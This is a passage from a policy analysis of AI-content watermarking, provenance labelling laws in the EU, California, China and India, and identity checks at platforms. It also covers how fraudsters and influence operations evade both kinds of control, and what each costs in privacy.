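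Indicator, the publication that audited nudification websites, reported a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool and no others, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own tools. A missing label doesn't prove that a platform ignored the metadata. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

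Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, compared the results with the metadata in the files and found that the platforms were checking different parts of the metadata. Google and OpenAI declare AI content inside Content Credentials, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta writes the same declaration in an older field for photo information.

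| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | What it read or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read Content Credentials but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read Meta's field and OpenAI's credentials but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI but missed Meta's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Read Meta's field but apparently not Content Credentials |

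LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies, which explains why both scored 67%. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content and none of Meta's. If each company supplied about a third of the uploads, YouTube must also have missed roughly half of the content from Google's tools, even though Google owns YouTube and holds the key to the watermark in its own images. The platforms therefore seem to have relied on metadata, even where a watermark was available as a backup.

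These were easy cases, because the testers used well-known tools and did not try to hide what they had done. A platform that misses a third of the openly marked content will do worse against people trying to deceive it.

### What the EU requires of AI companies and their users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that provide AI tools ("providers") and to those who use them ("deployers"). Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable with other companies' systems, as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone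 takes editorial responsibility for it.

A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The fraudster would therefore have to label the director's recording, but won't. An individual harasser who makes a fake nude of a former partner is probably not a deployer.

The European Commission's Code of Practice of June 2026 sets out detailed steps for meeting the providers' duty. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 50 applies to every provider. The Code specifies two layers of marking in most cases, signed and time-stamped metadata plus a hidden watermark, because no single technique meets all four requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and passages under 200 tokens are exempt. One layer is also enough for a product that keeps its output inside a closed environment. Gleiss Lutz's *New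 EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a guide from a German law firm, gives the example of a vending machine that displays AI recommendations on its own screen.

If someone puts a marked picture into another provider's AI tool, that provider must also keep the existing metadata in the result where feasible, according to IPTC. Providers must forbid users to remove marks, though a clause in the terms of service is unlikely to deter fraudsters.

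Each provider must offer a detector for its own content, generally free of charge, and delete whatever people submit after the check. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make excessive requests, but not regulators, police, journalists or researchers. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a provider may limit its text detector to verified experts.

Even with a free detector, the police still have to work out which company to ask. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists three ways to do this: a standard interface for sending queries, a shared detector run by a consortium, or a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the right detector. With a signpost, an investigator who has the director's recording could go straight to the voice tool's provider.

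These steps don't require the provider to identify its customer. The metadata only has to record whether AI made or altered the content, and the Code advises providers to keep private information out of any further details they add. Logging, which could link content to an account, is optional.

The Code has a gap for open-weight models. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the first draft would have placed firm duties on model developers that signed, while the final version only encourages them to build in marking. The law applies to AI systems offered to users, so a company that builds an app on an open-weight model has to mark the app's output, but someone who runs the same model at home for private purposes does not have to.

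The AI Act amendment that gave older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply also banned nudification apps and AI tools for making child sexual abuse material from that date. The ban doesn't depend on marks, because it forbids a type of product. It applies to the AI side of the business and doesn't require a host or card processor to find out who is behind such an app.

Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles the systems it supervises.

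### The platforms' place in EU law

None of this requires the video site to look for the voice tool's mark. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines generally do not treat a platform as a deployer if it only hosts or spreads content that other people made. The Code encourages platforms to preserve metadata but does not require them to. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, have signed the Code, but they signed the section for companies that make AI tools.

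The Digital Services Act places a looser duty on the largest platforms. Article 35 requires them to reduce the "systemic risks" their services create. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures they might take, so a platform can argue that it has chosen others. Slaughter and May point out that it is unclear how far the AI provider and the platform would each be liable if a bad actor strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely.

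Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) instead criticises the Code for opening image, audio and video detectors to everyone, which makes marks easier to evade in the formats where a determined deceiver has most to gain. It also criticises the Code for making forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, optional. The objection about access is sound in principle, but the audits suggest that the more immediate problem is that so few marks get checked, and closing the detectors would make that worse.

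### California, China and India go further down the chain

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users, and it requires them to offer a free detector, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). They must also put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. A provider could trace the identifier to a customer if it kept a record linking the two, but the Act does not require such a record.

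An amendment signed in October 2025 extends the Act to distribution from 1 January 2027. It covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it shows that AI made something, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed such data. The duty probably doesn't cover watermarks, because a company's secret pattern is not a published standard that a platform can read. So if the fraudster removes the metadata first, the video site may have no mark left that it is required to detect.

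From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures. This rule covers open-weight models, for which the EU's Code mostly relies on developers to act voluntarily. It does not cover copies that people already have.

China has required platforms to check since 1 September 2025. AI providers add visible labels to content that could mislead people and put a hidden label in every file's metadata, and users who post AI content must declare it. The platform reads the metadata and sorts uploads into three levels of certainty:

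- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

Grading the label by the strength of the evidence is sensible because it shows viewers how much the platform knows. The Chinese measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility. The provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months. This is a small know-your-customer rule inside a marking law, and it applies to the users most likely to need tracing. The Washington Post and Indicator did not test platforms inside China, so their results do not show how well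 the checks work there.

India's rules took effect in February 2026. Companies that offer AI tools must label the output and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier for the tool. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with "technical measures", and label synthetic content. Asking for a declaration takes little effort and will catch careless users, but catching those who lie depends on the platform's detection. Services must also warn users that they may disclose an offender's identity to a victim who complains, though they can disclose only the identity they have on file.

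| | Who must mark or label | Must platforms check for AI content? | Must anyone be identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI providers; people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes | No, though the largest must reduce systemic risks | No |
| California | Large AI providers | Yes, from January 2027, for standard provenance data | No |
| China | AI providers; users who post AI content | Yes, for metadata and other traces | Only users who receive content without a visible label |
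| India | Companies offering AI tools; users of large platforms, by declaration | Yes, large platforms must verify declarations | No advance check, but a service may name an offender to a victim |

Where platforms have to check content, they mostly check whether AI made it. A video site could fully comply with any of these laws, label the director's recording as AI-generated and still not know who uploaded it. Requirements to check identity come from other laws, such as the EU's rule on marketplace sellers and China's real-name rules.

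### What American bills overlooked

Most American proposals did not cover platforms. Fábrega and colleagues collected their 43 bills and laws by searching legislative trackers and official websites, and added six documents from government agencies. Two researchers first read 31 documents together to agree on themes, then divided up the rest. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The collection predates California's platform duties and leaves out Asia.

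Only seven of the 43 bills became law, and five of those made users responsible for disclosure. Elections were the most common concern, in 17 bills. That focus makes some sense, because a political campaign has a name and a reputation and will usually obey a labelling law, but a rule for users does much less about an anonymous fraudster.

Seventeen bills covered any content that AI had generated or altered, even in part. Read literally, this would include an email with corrected spelling and nearly every photograph from a modern phone, since phone cameras use AI to adjust brightness. If almost everything needs a label, people learn nothing from the label. Other bills were too narrow, covering only content that a reasonable person would think was real. Those bills would not cover obviously fake pornography of a real woman, which can still do her serious harm.

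All fourteen bills that made AI providers responsible for marking content required a mark on every output. Very short or predictable text can't be marked this way, so computer scientists define a watermark by the conditions under which it works. The EU's exemption for short text is closer to that approach.

Four bills proposed that the mark include details of the content's creation, and three of them passed. California and Colorado require the date and time. Utah's law calls for the initial author and anyone who later changed the content, which comes closer to using the mark for identification. Fábrega and colleagues warn that such details may expose users' private information and that a text watermark may have no room for them. Better payload designs have eased the space problem for longer passages, but not the privacy problem.

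Only two of the fourteen provider bills, both from California, mentioned detection. Under the other twelve, a company could in theory comply by using a hidden mark that nobody could find. Ten bills called for marks that were hard to remove, usually without specifying what the marks had to survive. One image mark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse, so a company can't be held to a requirement that marks be "robust" until someone specifies the test.

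The bills did not mention forgery. Fábrega and colleagues imagine someone accusing an AI company of generating an offensive image and citing the company's watermark as proof, although attackers can forge most current marks. A company can't safely use its own watermark to prove that it made an image either, because for most schemes someone can construct a key afterwards that fits any given picture. A law that treated the mark as proof of origin would give people a reason to forge it.

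### Is marking without audits only for show?

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that companies can gain a reputation for responsibility by announcing a watermark without letting anyone verify that it works. A strong, open system costs more, helps attackers and may drive users to competitors, so companies have an incentive to do the minimum.

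Their own experiment is limited. They marked answers to five prompts with the public version of SynthID-Text, then had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and a summary of each. The detector found the mark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewritten versions. But even the highest-scoring original reached only 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so the marks may have been weak from the start. The argument about incentives is more persuasive and doesn't depend on this test.

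Nemecek and colleagues propose three layers of control. The first is a shared library of tests that would subject every watermark to the same paraphrasing, compression and cropping, with the results published in a public register. The second is independent auditors, who would submit content to a company's detector without seeing its key, under limits to stop attackers from abusing the same access. The third is enforcement by a regulator.

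The EU now has the third layer and parts of the other two. EU law requires providers to mark AI content, test their marking methods and offer detectors, with large fines for breaches. The European Commission presents the Code as the predictable way to comply. Signatories can rely on its measures across the EU, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them case by case. Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing gives. Wilson Sonsini describes a presumption of compliance, while Gleiss Lutz denies that there is a genuine presumption. The Code's text supports Gleiss Lutz's view, since it states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

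The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list, though the law binds them too if they offer AI tools in the EU. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, says that Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI are working with Google on its SynthID watermark. This is some evidence against the prediction that each company would use only its own system, although several of these companies also had a legal deadline to meet.

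Google and Meta signed with reservations. Massin warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help, and Meta made almost the same complaint (PPC Land, 2026). The concern is reasonable for visible labels, but it is a poor argument against hidden marks, which viewers never see, or against independent tests of those marks.

The Code's approach to testing is the part that most resembles what Nemecek and colleagues feared. No recognised benchmark exists yet, so a provider can show compliance through its own documented tests, which the authorities may review. In comments on the second draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger public reporting requirements, which would let outsiders compare companies.

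Early results give reason for doubt. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six detectors recognised every image from its own company's tool. Some companies may have been late, since the Californian duty was ten days old and the EU's grace period for older systems had not ended. EBU (2026), the association of public broadcasters, notes that Meta, TikTok and others introduced detectors over the summer. But lateness does not explain why five of the six detectors missed at least some of their own company's images, which should be the easiest to recognise.

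Regulators can check this without waiting for a benchmark. Indicator's March audit took a few weeks and used ordinary accounts. A market surveillance authority could repeat it every few months with more files, including cropped, compressed or screenshotted copies, and publish each company's score. It could fine a provider whose marks failed, but current EU law gives it much less power over a platform that discards working marks.

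## Which kinds of evasion defeat which approach?

Someone who wants to hide the source of AI content can defeat a watermark by using a system that doesn't add one, removing the mark, or posting where nobody checks for it. They can defeat an identity check by finding a business that doesn't make one, giving a false name, or staying too small for anyone to follow up. Each approach works only if all three of its steps succeed, so the share of content it catches is the product of the success rates at each step.

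These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 60% of deceptive AI content comes from systems that watermark their output, the watermark survives in half of those items, and someone runs the right detector on 40% of the items that still have it. Suppose also that 70% of the content passes through an intermediary that checks identities, 60% of those identities are true, and someone follows up half of the cases with a true identity.

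- Watermark: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, so detectors flag 12% of the content.
- Attribution: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so investigators can name someone for 21%.

Attribution's 21% is higher than watermarking's 12% only because of the numbers chosen, and flagging content is different from naming a person. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which improvements would help most. Under these assumptions, a watermark that always survived would raise the 12% to 24%, while getting every platform to run the detector would raise it to 30%. For attribution, universal identity checks would raise the 21% to 30%, but following up every case would raise it to 42%, so hiring investigators would achieve more than checking more identities.

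Using both approaches would catch between 21% and 33% of the content, depending on how often they catch the same items. The overlap is probably large, because someone who seeks out an unmarked model is also likely to give a false name.

The model gives a leaving-party joke and a million-dollar fraud equal weight. It leaves out timing, although a flag at upload can stop a recording and identifying someone two years later is too late to do so. It also excludes penalties that don't require a name, such as withheld payments. It counts a stolen identity only as a failure to name anyone, but in practice the police may pursue an innocent person, and a forged watermark can do similar damage. Finally, it describes average content, as if people chose their tools and platforms at random.

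### When people choose their route

When a fraudster can choose which services to use, the weakest generator or intermediary matters more than the average one. A fraudster who knows which voice tools mark their output will use one that doesn't. For that fraudster the 60% becomes zero, and so does the product, however good the detectors are. Identity checks have the same weakness in theory, because the 70% also becomes zero if the fraudster can find a video site that makes no checks.

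How much this matters depends on whether the weakest option is good enough for the fraudster. Several open-weight models perform about as well as closed ones, so a fraudster gives up little by avoiding a watermark. A lax advertising network, however, may have a small audience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advertising the director's recording on a large network would bring in $10,000, but the fraudster would have a 50% chance of being named and losing $15,000. A small network would bring in $5,000, with a 10% chance of the same loss. The expected gain is $2,500 on the large network and $3,500 on the small one, so the fraudster picks the small one. The chance of naming the fraudster falls from 50% to 10%, but the shareholders lose half as much.

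The fraudster also needs only one voice tool but six kinds of business: a video site, a social network, a telephone company, a registrar, a host and a card processor. If each independently had a 21% chance of producing the true name, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.79⁶, or 76%. If the fraudster found businesses with only a 5% chance each, the combined chance would still be 26%. The real figure is probably lower, because one convincing false identity may work at all six.

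The best evidence of what happens when only some places check advertisers' identities comes from internal Meta documents, which Reuters reviewed and Carrier Management (2025) republished. In 2024 Taiwan told Meta to verify every advertiser or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports far larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but it also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal for complaints. The 29% is probably closer to the effect of verification alone.

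Many of the blocked advertisements kept running elsewhere. Fraudulent advertisers often target several countries at once, and when Taiwan's rule excluded an advertiser, Meta's software showed its advertisements more often to users in other countries, without the advertiser having to do anything. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless it applied worldwide, much as spammers moved from .cn to .ru domains.

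Some verified advertisers were dishonest too. In one internal analysis, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still produced a substantial share.

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by turning some away. It told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and denied trying to stall regulation. According to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), a Meta policy director said in November 2026 that half of its advertisers were verified, and the company is aiming for 90%. Google had passed 90% by 2025. In preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, the EU called for better verification, Abdullahi reported on 4 December in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads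 on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

### How the four groups differ

People differ in how much they know about these controls, what they can spend and how many businesses they need.

| Who | Watermark | Identity checks at intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Careless users | Often works, because they use popular tools and don't remove marks on purpose. Editing may still destroy the mark. | Works well, because they post under their own names. |
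| Commercial spammers and fraudsters | Weak. They can switch to an unmarked model, or use one removal method on thousands of items. | Strongest where they collect money. They need several services, and a bank or distributor can hold their income back. |
| Individual harassers | Sometimes works, because they may not know or care about the mark. It shows that a picture is fake, not who made it. | Weak when they use a messaging group, which may have only a telephone number on file. |
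| Organised or state-backed operations | Very weak. They can run their own models, and they have a motive to forge marks on genuine recordings. | Weak. They can afford companies, false identities and real employees, though payments may leave a trail. |

Harassment victims often already suspect someone, so they may need proof more than a name. If providers used a separate watermark key for each customer, the watermark could supply that proof.

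### When the name on file is the wrong one

A stolen identity can pass a check against an official register because the person exists. According to the US Justice Department, a Ukrainian man pleaded guilty in November 2025 in a scheme to steal Americans' identities and sell them to North Korean IT workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 American companies. Employers generally learn more about a new worker than a video site does about an uploader. OCCRP's *Guilty Plea in New York in Massive $67 Million Identity Theft* (2026) describes a laundering scheme that used the stolen identities of thousands of US residents. An investigator following the records in such a case would first reach the victims of the theft.

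Hired identities cause a different error, in which the identity check leads to the wrong person. If the fraudster pays a student to open the advertising account, the name is real and the student can be found, but the student may know nothing about the recording. If the fraudster uses a shell company, the distributor's file contains a genuine company number and perhaps the name of a paid director. Reliable figures on how often either happens are hard to find.

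Sometimes the company that should check customers' identities is suspected of taking part in the fraud. Stricter identity rules achieve little if its managers want the customer's business. In November 2025, police in several countries arrested 18 people over a suspected €300 million fraud built on fake online subscriptions. Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced that five of them were executives of four German payment companies.

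Resellers put another business between the platform and the person responsible. Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, tested this in an article that the Taipei Times (2025) carried. He gave three resellers of Meta advertising his real name and told them he wanted to break Meta's rules. Each set him up with an account under a larger agency for a signup fee of $30 or less, plus a commission. His advertisements hinting at returns of 10% a week reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He could not show them in Taiwan or Singapore, where Meta has to verify advertisers, so the local rules still restricted a rented account.

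Meta's policy limits its Chinese partner agencies to serving businesses in China and forbids them to work with foreign resellers. Yet the accounts Horwitz rented from resellers in Vietnam and Estonia came through Chinese agencies. Meta calculated that about 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese advertising sales in 2024, or more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to Reuters reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly decides to accept high levels of fraudulent Chinese ads*. That figure covers all sales through China, not only those involving resellers.

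Private messaging partly defeats both approaches. A service that encrypts messages end to end can't run a watermark detector on them on its own servers. It may know the sender's telephone number, but a forwarded picture doesn't show who sent it first. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which people's computers exchange files directly, may involve no company that knows the sender. The watermark works somewhat better because it stays in the file. Someone who receives a marked picture can upload it to a public detector, even if it has passed through twenty group chats. The number of harmful AI images that circulate this way is unknown, for the same reason that they are hard to trace.

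### What an account costs

Most platforms ask a new user only for a code sent by text message, not for a passport. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one verification on more than 500 platforms. The index covers 197 countries, according to the team's paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

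| Country of the telephone number | Average price, July 2024 to July 2025 | Cost of 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. If that is right, identity checks by telephone companies make fake accounts more expensive on every platform that relies on telephone numbers. But buyers can choose the cheapest country, because most readers won't notice if a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number.

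WhatsApp and Telegram users can see where a number comes from, which makes local numbers more valuable. Verifications averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.10 for Instagram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. The rises suggest that influence operations were buying accounts, but price data can't identify the buyers.

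Listed prices also understate the cost of an account that works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay 26 cents for every attempt, each verified account would cost about $1.24 at the 21% success rate.

Fake accounts are plentiful. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes a network that offered criminals telephone numbers from more than 80 countries and set up close to 50 million fake accounts. Police seized 40,000 SIM cards, or about one card for every 1,250 accounts if no other cards were involved. The fraud had just over 3,000 known victims in the two countries.

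Accounts that have passed stricter checks are on sale too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists Google advertising accounts under trusted agencies, priced from £5 to €300, and TikTok accounts that sellers claim have passed China's real-name check. Some sellers may be cheating their customers.

Other sellers offer accounts that someone has used for years. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 on sale across five platforms. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on a single marketplace, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged about $730, so the asking prices are a poor guide to the market's size. Once an account is sold, even a perfect identity check at sign-up identifies the previous owner, so a platform has to check again when the account's pattern of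 use changes.

### A research centre with real researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that went well beyond buying accounts. In the first, people who appeared to be in Russia ran the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they controlled the centre through an invented person called Mia Clark and hired salaried researchers in the region. The centre published more than 60 articles. OpenAI concluded that the employees did not know whom they were working for.

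Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the work was the employees' own, so a text watermark would have found little in those articles. An identity check could have failed just as badly. If a web host had asked for a passport, one of the researchers could have supplied a genuine one in good faith, and the host would have recorded the true name and address of someone who was also being deceived. To be effective, the checks would have had to identify whoever paid the salaries.

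The operation did use AI for other material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. It also got a false story into the news with very little technology. The operatives claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one such event took place. A member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish report about it, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation's reach at five on its six-point scale, the highest rating it had reported until then.

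The second campaign, from Iran, used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. A simple check might have exposed them, such as an editor asking to see a document or speak on a video call. But none of the know-your-customer rules described so far cover editors. OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts, so the intermediaries that mattered most had the fewest formal checks.

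The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that an earlier Russian front, which OpenAI exposed in August, listed experts who had never agreed to take part, including some at the Council. Anyone who looked up the names would have found real experts with good reputations.

OpenAI found the October operations through their ChatGPT accounts. The Russians had used the chatbot mainly to write reports for their superiors, some of which exaggerated their success. They got around OpenAI's ban on users in Russia by disguising their location, but OpenAI could still identify them from what they typed. This is evidence that providers should monitor their own customers, which neither a watermark nor a check at a distributor replaces. Such monitoring would not have worked if the operatives had written their reports with an open-weight model on their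 own computers.

Payment records may also help. Lautman cites a July investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude in the name of a man coordinating activities in Africa for Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI sees possible links between Politology and the research centre, but nobody has shown that the invoices were for the centre's accounts.

### Starting again after being caught

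A method for removing a watermark is reusable. If the fraudster spends $500 worth of time learning to strip the voice tool's mark, the cost is 50 cents per recording for 1,000 recordings and 5 cents for 10,000. (These figures are also invented.) The fraudster can also publish the method, so others pay nothing. The provider can change its watermark, but a rewriting program that replaces the words will probably defeat the next text watermark too.

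Once an identity is reported, a fraudster may need a new one. Suppose a video site closes each account after 20 recordings. If a new account costs 10 cents, the fraudster pays half a cent per recording, which is no deterrent. If a new account requires a checked identity costing $200, the cost rises to $10 per recording and doesn't fall as the fraudster makes more. One report can also expose everything else under the same account, while finding a watermark in one recording doesn't reveal other recordings whose watermarks have been removed.

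This advantage exists only if a closed account is hard to replace. Carrier Management reports that a banned Meta advertiser could sign up again, since most advertising required only a user account with an email address or phone number. AI providers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the return of a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools. A ban by one provider does little to stop someone who can use several. Merchant accounts are the clearest contrast, because a spammer who lost one might also lose months of withheld income.

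### When AI makes an identity cheaper

Some businesses check identity by asking for a photograph of a passport. Customers of the website OnlyFake could generate fake images of American passports, driving licences for all 50 states and passports for about 56 other countries, and choose whether the result looked like a scan or a photograph of a document on a table. They could buy up to 1,000 at once. The site produced at least 10,000 between 2021 and 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, and customers used them to get past checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

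The operator agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, or at most about $120 per document. That is hundreds of times the price of an American text-message verification, but low for something that might be used to open a bank account. AI's contribution is less clear. *'OnlyFake' Website Operator Cops To $1.2M ID Fraud Scheme* (Brush, 2026) reports that prosecutors called the site AI-driven, but the Justice Department's announcement describes a menu of options and doesn't mention AI. Ordinary template-filling software could have done much of the same work. No price series spanning the arrival of image generators is available to settle the question.

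AI should help evaders most where a check consists of looking at a picture or reading text. The FCC's proposed warning signs for telephone companies include a website with stock photographs in place of real staff, but an image generator can now produce original pictures of people who don't exist. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets.

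Fake ID images should matter much less where the business asks a third party to confirm the identity. A Danish registrant has to log in with the national electronic ID, so a picture of a passport is no use. A bank that holds back part of a new seller's revenue also has some protection, however good the seller's documents looked. Fraudsters can still steal a real person's login or pay someone to log in for them, but both are harder to do thousands of times than generating images.

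A bank could also use watermarks to protect its identity checks, by running AI companies' detectors on the photographs of passports that customers send in. Few honest applicants have a reason to submit an AI-generated passport, so a mark would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than it would be in a student's essay. The bank would catch only people who used a marked tool and left the mark in place. An honest customer might have used the same tool to sharpen a blurred photograph, so the bank would need to ask for a new one before refusing anyone.

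## What does each approach cost in privacy and anonymity?

A business that asks its customers for identity documents will collect them mostly from honest people. Suppose the invented video site has ten million uploaders, of whom 2,000 are fraudsters. If it checks everyone, it will hold documents from about 5,000 honest people for every fraudster, and some of the fraudsters' documents will be fake.

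Some honest people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Suppose an engineer at the same company knows that her managers falsified a safety test. She writes a script, has the AI voice tool read it so that colleagues won't recognise her voice, and posts the recording on the video site. Her managers would want to find her as much as the shareholders want to find the fraudster, and the same records could identify either of them.

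### Who learns what

| Record | Who is in it | What it reveals | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark | Everyone who uses the tool | That the tool probably made the item | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Watermark with an account number | Everyone who uses the tool | Which account made the item | Whoever holds the key |
| Generation log | Everyone who uses the tool | Everything the customer asked for, published or not | The provider, and anyone who gets the log by court order or theft |
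| KYC record | Every customer of the intermediary | A name, an address and often an identity document | The intermediary, any firm that does its checks, and anyone who gets the file by court order or theft |

Even a plain watermark reveals something about who made a recording. If the company has 1,000 employees and 50 of them use that voice tool, finding the mark cuts the list of suspects to 50. Privacy researchers measure this loss of anonymity in bits, each of which halves the number of suspects. The mark reveals about 4.3 bits about the engineer, and picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10. The managers could also use the mark to dismiss her recording as an AI fake, even though every word of it is true.

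A 30-bit account number, which a long enough text can carry, would identify her among a billion customers. It would also let the holder of the key connect recordings she had posted under different pseudonyms, even without knowing her name. A provider can prevent this by putting a new random number in each item, but then it needs a table matching the numbers to accounts, and somebody could demand or steal it.

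A generation log is more revealing because it includes drafts. The engineer's first version might have named the laboratory where she worked. ElevenLabs said in early 2023 that it could trace any audio it had generated to a specific user, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. A year later, the company traced the fake Biden call to a user, according to a source cited by Fortune (2024).

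These records are more dangerous in combination. The managers' lawyers can learn from the plain watermark which provider to take to court. The provider's log then identifies the account, which may be linked to a passport. How much a plain watermark reduces privacy therefore depends mostly on what else the provider keeps.

### The dots on a printed page

For decades, many colour laser printers have hidden an identifying mark on every page, a pattern of tiny yellow dots that is almost invisible without a magnifier or blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox model. A grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated across the page, encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Some of the dots served only to catch reading errors, like the check bits in a watermark payload.

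Xerox developed the dots to reassure governments that people wouldn't use its colour copiers to counterfeit money. But printers add the same dots to political leaflets, and most owners didn't know about them. The dots identify only the machine, so an investigator still needs a sales or service record to find its owner, just as an investigator with a watermark's payload needs an account file to find the user.

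The best-known case is Reality Winner, who leaked a secret report on Russian hacking to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The site published a scan in which outside experts could read the dots and work out when she had printed it. The dots may not have mattered, however, because ordinary access records were enough to identify her. According to the FBI, an internal audit found that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

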